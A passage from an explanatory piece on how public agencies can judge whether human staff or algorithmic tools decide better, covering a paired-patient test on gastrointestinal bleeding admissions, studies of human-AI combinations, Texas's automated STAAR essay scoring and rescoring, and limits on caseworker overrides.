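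Suppose there are 100 matched pairs of patients. In 90 of them, the doctor made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome, so exchanging her two decisions would not change her number of errors. In nine of the other ten, she admitted the patient who needed treatment. Tossing a fair coin would do at least as well only about 1 per cent of the time, so she probably had information that the tool lacked.

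With real data, a computer simulates a coin toss for each pair and swaps the two decisions on heads. It then counts the errors in the altered data and repeats this, for instance, 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of altered datasets with fewer errors than the doctor made, with ties broken at random. The cost ratio doesn't matter because each pair the doctor gets the wrong way round contains exactly one false alarm and one miss.

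An agency could even use decisions that doctors made after seeing the algorithm's score. If the same facts always produce the same score, two patients with the same facts had the same score, so seeing it cannot explain why the doctor treated them differently.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The tool was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for factors such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Patients counted as needing admission if they received urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

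| Rule | Patients admitted | Admitted, among those who needed it | Sent home, among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

About 42 per cent of the patients needed admission. Admitting only those with a score above 2 would therefore have avoided about 110 of the doctors' needless admissions per 1,000 patients and added roughly eight misses. On these figures, the score does better unless the hospital considers a miss at least 13 times as bad as a needless admission. The hospital might, since a missed patient can bleed to death.

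The doctors nevertheless passed the test easily. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical recorded facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed the number of errors. The doctors had chosen correctly in 42 of those 44.

This result supports using what the doctors know, but not necessarily letting them make the final decision. They may have asked whether a patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and which the score leaves out. If that was their main advantage, the hospital could record the answer and add it to the tool.

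The test may also have made the doctors look more accurate than they were. Alur and colleagues point out that specialists, rather than the emergency doctors, decided who needed urgent treatment, and that the hospitals could see which patients came back. They think this substantially reduces the problem of selective labels. But patients can receive urgent treatment in hospital only if they are admitted. If some of the patients sent home would have received it had they stayed, then admitting patients made it more likely that they would be recorded as needing admission. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that affect the outcome.

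An agency therefore needs outcomes for people on both sides of the decision, which a bail court lacks. It also needs many pairs of cases with matching records. With 800 recorded features, as in Allegheny County, hardly any two families would match. The county could instead pair families with the same score, which would test whether its screeners add anything to that tool. If they appeared to add nothing, the county might still have other reasons to want them to decide, and Alur and colleagues warn against treating their test as a recommendation to automate.

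### Whether the person and the tool do better together

Showing a person the tool's output is justified on accuracy if the aided decision is more accurate than both the person's unaided decision and the tool's own result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compiles 370 comparisons of this kind from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the combination did better.

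| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

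AI usually helped people, but on average the better of the two alone outperformed the two together. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites an earlier count in which the aided person did best in only 16 of 53 articles.

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI.

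If this pattern held in public agencies, an agency could decide from the first two results alone, showing the tool's output to staff who outperform the tool and following the tool directly where it outperforms them. But the results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers. Dane County does not fit the pattern. Its tool would have raised far more false alarms than the judge, yet seeing the tool's recommendation did not detectably improve the judge's decisions.

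The comparison with the better of the two is also a hard standard to meet. Researchers identify the better one after seeing the results, and in a small experiment part of its lead may be luck, whereas an agency has to choose beforehand. To apply this criterion properly, the agency needs to measure all three results on comparable cases, which neither MASAI nor the Colorado trial did.

An agency can assign each case in advance to either its staff or the tool, instead of having both judge every case. Suppose it has 100 routine cases and 100 complicated ones. Its staff would make 20 errors on the routine cases and 15 on the complicated ones, while the tool would make 10 and 25. Either alone would make 35 errors. Giving the tool the routine cases and staff the complicated ones would reduce the total to 25.

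Computer scientists have developed methods that learn such a division from past cases, including one by David Madras and colleagues in 2018 and another by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020. These methods generally estimate the expected harm from errors by the person and by the tool for each kind of case, then send the case to whichever has the lower expected harm. Experimental evidence on dividing work in advance is limited. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected assigned separate parts of a task beforehand. The average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

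To divide cases between human evaluators and a tool, the agency would have to know how well each performs on each kind of case. The tool's uncertainty is not enough to go on, because people may find the same cases hard, as radiologists did in the Dutch mammography study. The worst-case rule from Dane County offers some protection where outcomes are missing. Once each case is judged only by a person or only by the tool, the agency stops seeing disagreements and may not notice when the division has become outdated. It would need to keep giving a random sample of cases to both.

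McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the tool's advice instead. In their online experiment, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with recommendations from randomly assigned algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that its advice would change only the decisions participants were unsure about. Participants who used it did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone.

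To copy this approach, an agency would first need to record its staff's unaided decisions and find out where they go wrong. It could also randomise the recommendations and compare the outcomes. The experiment is a good reason to run a trial, which is still needed because staff whose decisions have real consequences may respond differently to the advice.

### Agreement as a yardstick when there is no outcome

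Because no later event reveals the correct mark for a pupil's essay, an agency can instead compare how often the tool agrees with human markers to how often human markers agree with one another. Texas does this for written answers in its STAAR school tests. A low score does not hold back a high-school pupil, as Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026) explains, but the scores count heavily towards the A-to-F rating the state gives each school and district.

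Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the automated scoring engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other, and its scores must have a similar distribution to theirs. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that developers trained the engine on 3,000 answers that had each gone through two rounds of human scoring. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the following year.

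The engine marks every answer written in English, and at least a quarter then go to human scorers. About 10 per cent go at random, as a check. Others go because the engine flags them as unusual, for example because they contain words that were not in its training data. The rest are answers on which the engine has low confidence, often because they fall on the border between two marks. The scorers do not see the engine's mark. The state uses the scorers' mark whenever there is one and the engine's mark otherwise.

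The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts, of which about 28 per cent went to human scorers. The scoring engine met the agency's criteria on the random sample but performed poorly on the low-confidence answers. The agency concludes that its rule is picking out the answers that need a person. This is reasonable if human scorers agree with each other about those answers. If they do not, the agency has replaced the engine's uncertain mark with another uncertain mark that depends on who scored the answer.

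A tool can pass the agreement test while treating some people badly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays are good but unconventional. Two human scorers agree on 700 of the ordinary essays and 35 of the unconventional ones. The engine agrees with a human scorer on 730 of the ordinary essays but only five of the unconventional ones. Both agreement rates are 73.5%, but if the human marks are right, the engine gets 45 of the 50 unconventional essays wrong. Texas reduces this risk by sending unusual answers to human scorers and checking agreement separately for different groups of pupils.

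Those checks would not reveal a fault that the scorers share. If people give long essays higher marks than they deserve, an engine trained on their marks will probably do the same, and its marks will closely match theirs. An agency that judges an engine by its agreement with human scorers needs two people to mark a random sample independently, with separate results for the groups and kinds of answer it is concerned about. It also needs some other reason to trust its scorers.

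### What rescoring in Texas can show

Districts can ask a person to rescore an answer. The Dallas school district did so for thousands of tests, and about a third of the scores went up, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. The radio station 96.9 KISS FM reports that scores rose on 35 per cent of 5,420 tests, compared with 43 per cent of more than 4,600 the year before.

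These percentages don't measure the engine's error rate. Rescoring costs $50 per pupil, according to ATPE's *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, and the state waives the fee if the score changes, so districts have good reason to choose tests whose scores look too low. The percentages also count only increases, so they leave out any essay that the engine scored too high.

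Even if people had marked every essay first, a second person would have raised some of the marks. Texas could learn much more from the engine's figures if it also rescored a similar selection of essays that people had marked first. If 35 per cent of the engine's marks rose and 15 per cent of the human marks did, the engine would probably be too harsh on that kind of essay. If both figures were 35 per cent, the problem would be that essay marking is inconsistent in general.

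In a dispute with the state, district officials pointed out that rescoring often raised marks. The judge, Brister, was not persuaded, writing that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human grader agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'". The state still acts on the new human mark, which favours districts that can afford to pay for unsuccessful rescoring requests.

Texas Education Agency's *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events* has since announced automatic rescoring of essays when a pupil is within one raw point of the next performance level. This is a sensible use of a third review because it focuses on cases where a different mark could change the result. However, it does not cover pupils who narrowly reached a level by mistake.

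Some marking errors in Texas do not involve the engine. In September 2026, Texas Public Radio (2026) reported score changes in 11 districts, which raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. The state education agency said that the engine had not marked any of the affected answers.

### How far a score moves the decision

Selective college admissions have no correct result, because a college weighs many aims when it chooses a class. Lee and colleagues therefore measured whether an algorithmic score changed admissions officers' decisions, without trying to determine which was right.

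One experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Researchers trained two models on slightly different past data to predict who would be admitted. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73 per cent of applicants. Admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random for each application.

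Where the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so an increase of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chance by about a quarter. The officers clearly did not follow the scores mechanically, but the experiment does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to a rejected applicant.

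The experiment cannot show whether the officers gave the score little weight or used it but ignored small differences. Every group had a score, so it also cannot show how seeing one at all affected decisions. The university presented the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off. Officials who must justify each departure from a score might be much more sensitive to it.

An agency could use the same method to find out whether its staff are really making their own decisions, which European law treats as important. It would need two equally defensible models and a very large number of cases randomly assigned between them. If decisions barely changed with the score, the agency could treat them as mostly its staff's own and ask whether the tool was worth paying for. If they changed a lot, the outcome of some people's cases would depend on which model the agency used.

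Disagreement between models also matters to an agency that plans to follow its tool, because another equally accurate model might have reached the same result as the human evaluator. The agency could run a second model and send a case for further review if the two models would lead to different actions.

### Limiting the number of overrides

An agency might generally follow the tool but allow staff a fixed number of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how a caseworker should use these overrides. In their model, the default gives a scarce service to the neediest household, but sometimes another household would benefit more. The caseworker sees how much more benefit an override would bring, then decides whether to use one now or save it.

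The simplest version has two periods and one override. In the second period, the caseworker should use the override for any gain, since it is then worthless to save. In the first, she should use it only if the gain is at least what she can expect from saving it, which is

(1 − p) × the average gain when an override would help.

Here p is the chance that the default is already the best choice. Suppose p is one half and a helpful override gains 2, 4 or 12 weeks of stable housing with equal probability, for an average of 6. The threshold is then 3 weeks. She should override immediately for a gain of 4 or 12 weeks and wait if the gain is 2.

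If every gain were ten times as large, the threshold would be too, and she would make the same choices. Her choices depend instead on how the gains are spread out. Suppose a helpful override gains 2 weeks nine times in ten and 42 weeks one time in ten. The average is still 6 and the threshold is still 3, but she should now wait for the rare large gain. She would use the override in the first period only 5 per cent of the time, down from a third. With more periods and overrides, the threshold is the value of having one more override left for the remaining cases.

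Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers used their own judgement, with no algorithmic tool and no explicit limit on overrides. The researchers reconstructed a default rule by fitting a simple decision tree to the caseworkers' placements, then counted departures from it as overrides. Some of these departures may only reflect errors in how the tree described the caseworkers' decisions.

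When the reconstructed rule favoured transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to choose an emergency shelter instead if more households had recently left transitional housing. A rise of one standard deviation in departures, about four households in a week, was associated with 19 per cent lower odds of that choice. This fits the model, but almost any account of scarce housing would predict it. The odds of an override were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, though the researchers acknowledge that difficult cases may have accumulated over the weekend.

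The data do not show that a limit on overrides improves decisions. The model assumes that the caseworker can see how much each override would gain, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city apparently could not tell which of their overrides would help. If staff can recognise their strongest cases for an override, a limit will mainly remove the weaker ones. Otherwise, it will reduce useful and harmful overrides alike. Before setting a limit, an agency needs to know how large the gains from past overrides were, how well staff predicted them and how often worthwhile opportunities arise.

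A limit on overrides is easier to defend when the service is scarce, because a place in transitional housing given to one household is unavailable to another. It is much harder to defend in fraud cases, where correcting one false accusation does not prevent the agency from correcting the next. A strict limit would also conflict with the EU AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to override a high-risk system in any particular case.

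Even for scarce services, two identical households could get different results because one applied after the caseworker had used her last override. The agency could reduce this problem by setting a fixed threshold for the expected gain and letting the number of overrides vary, as long as it had enough places.
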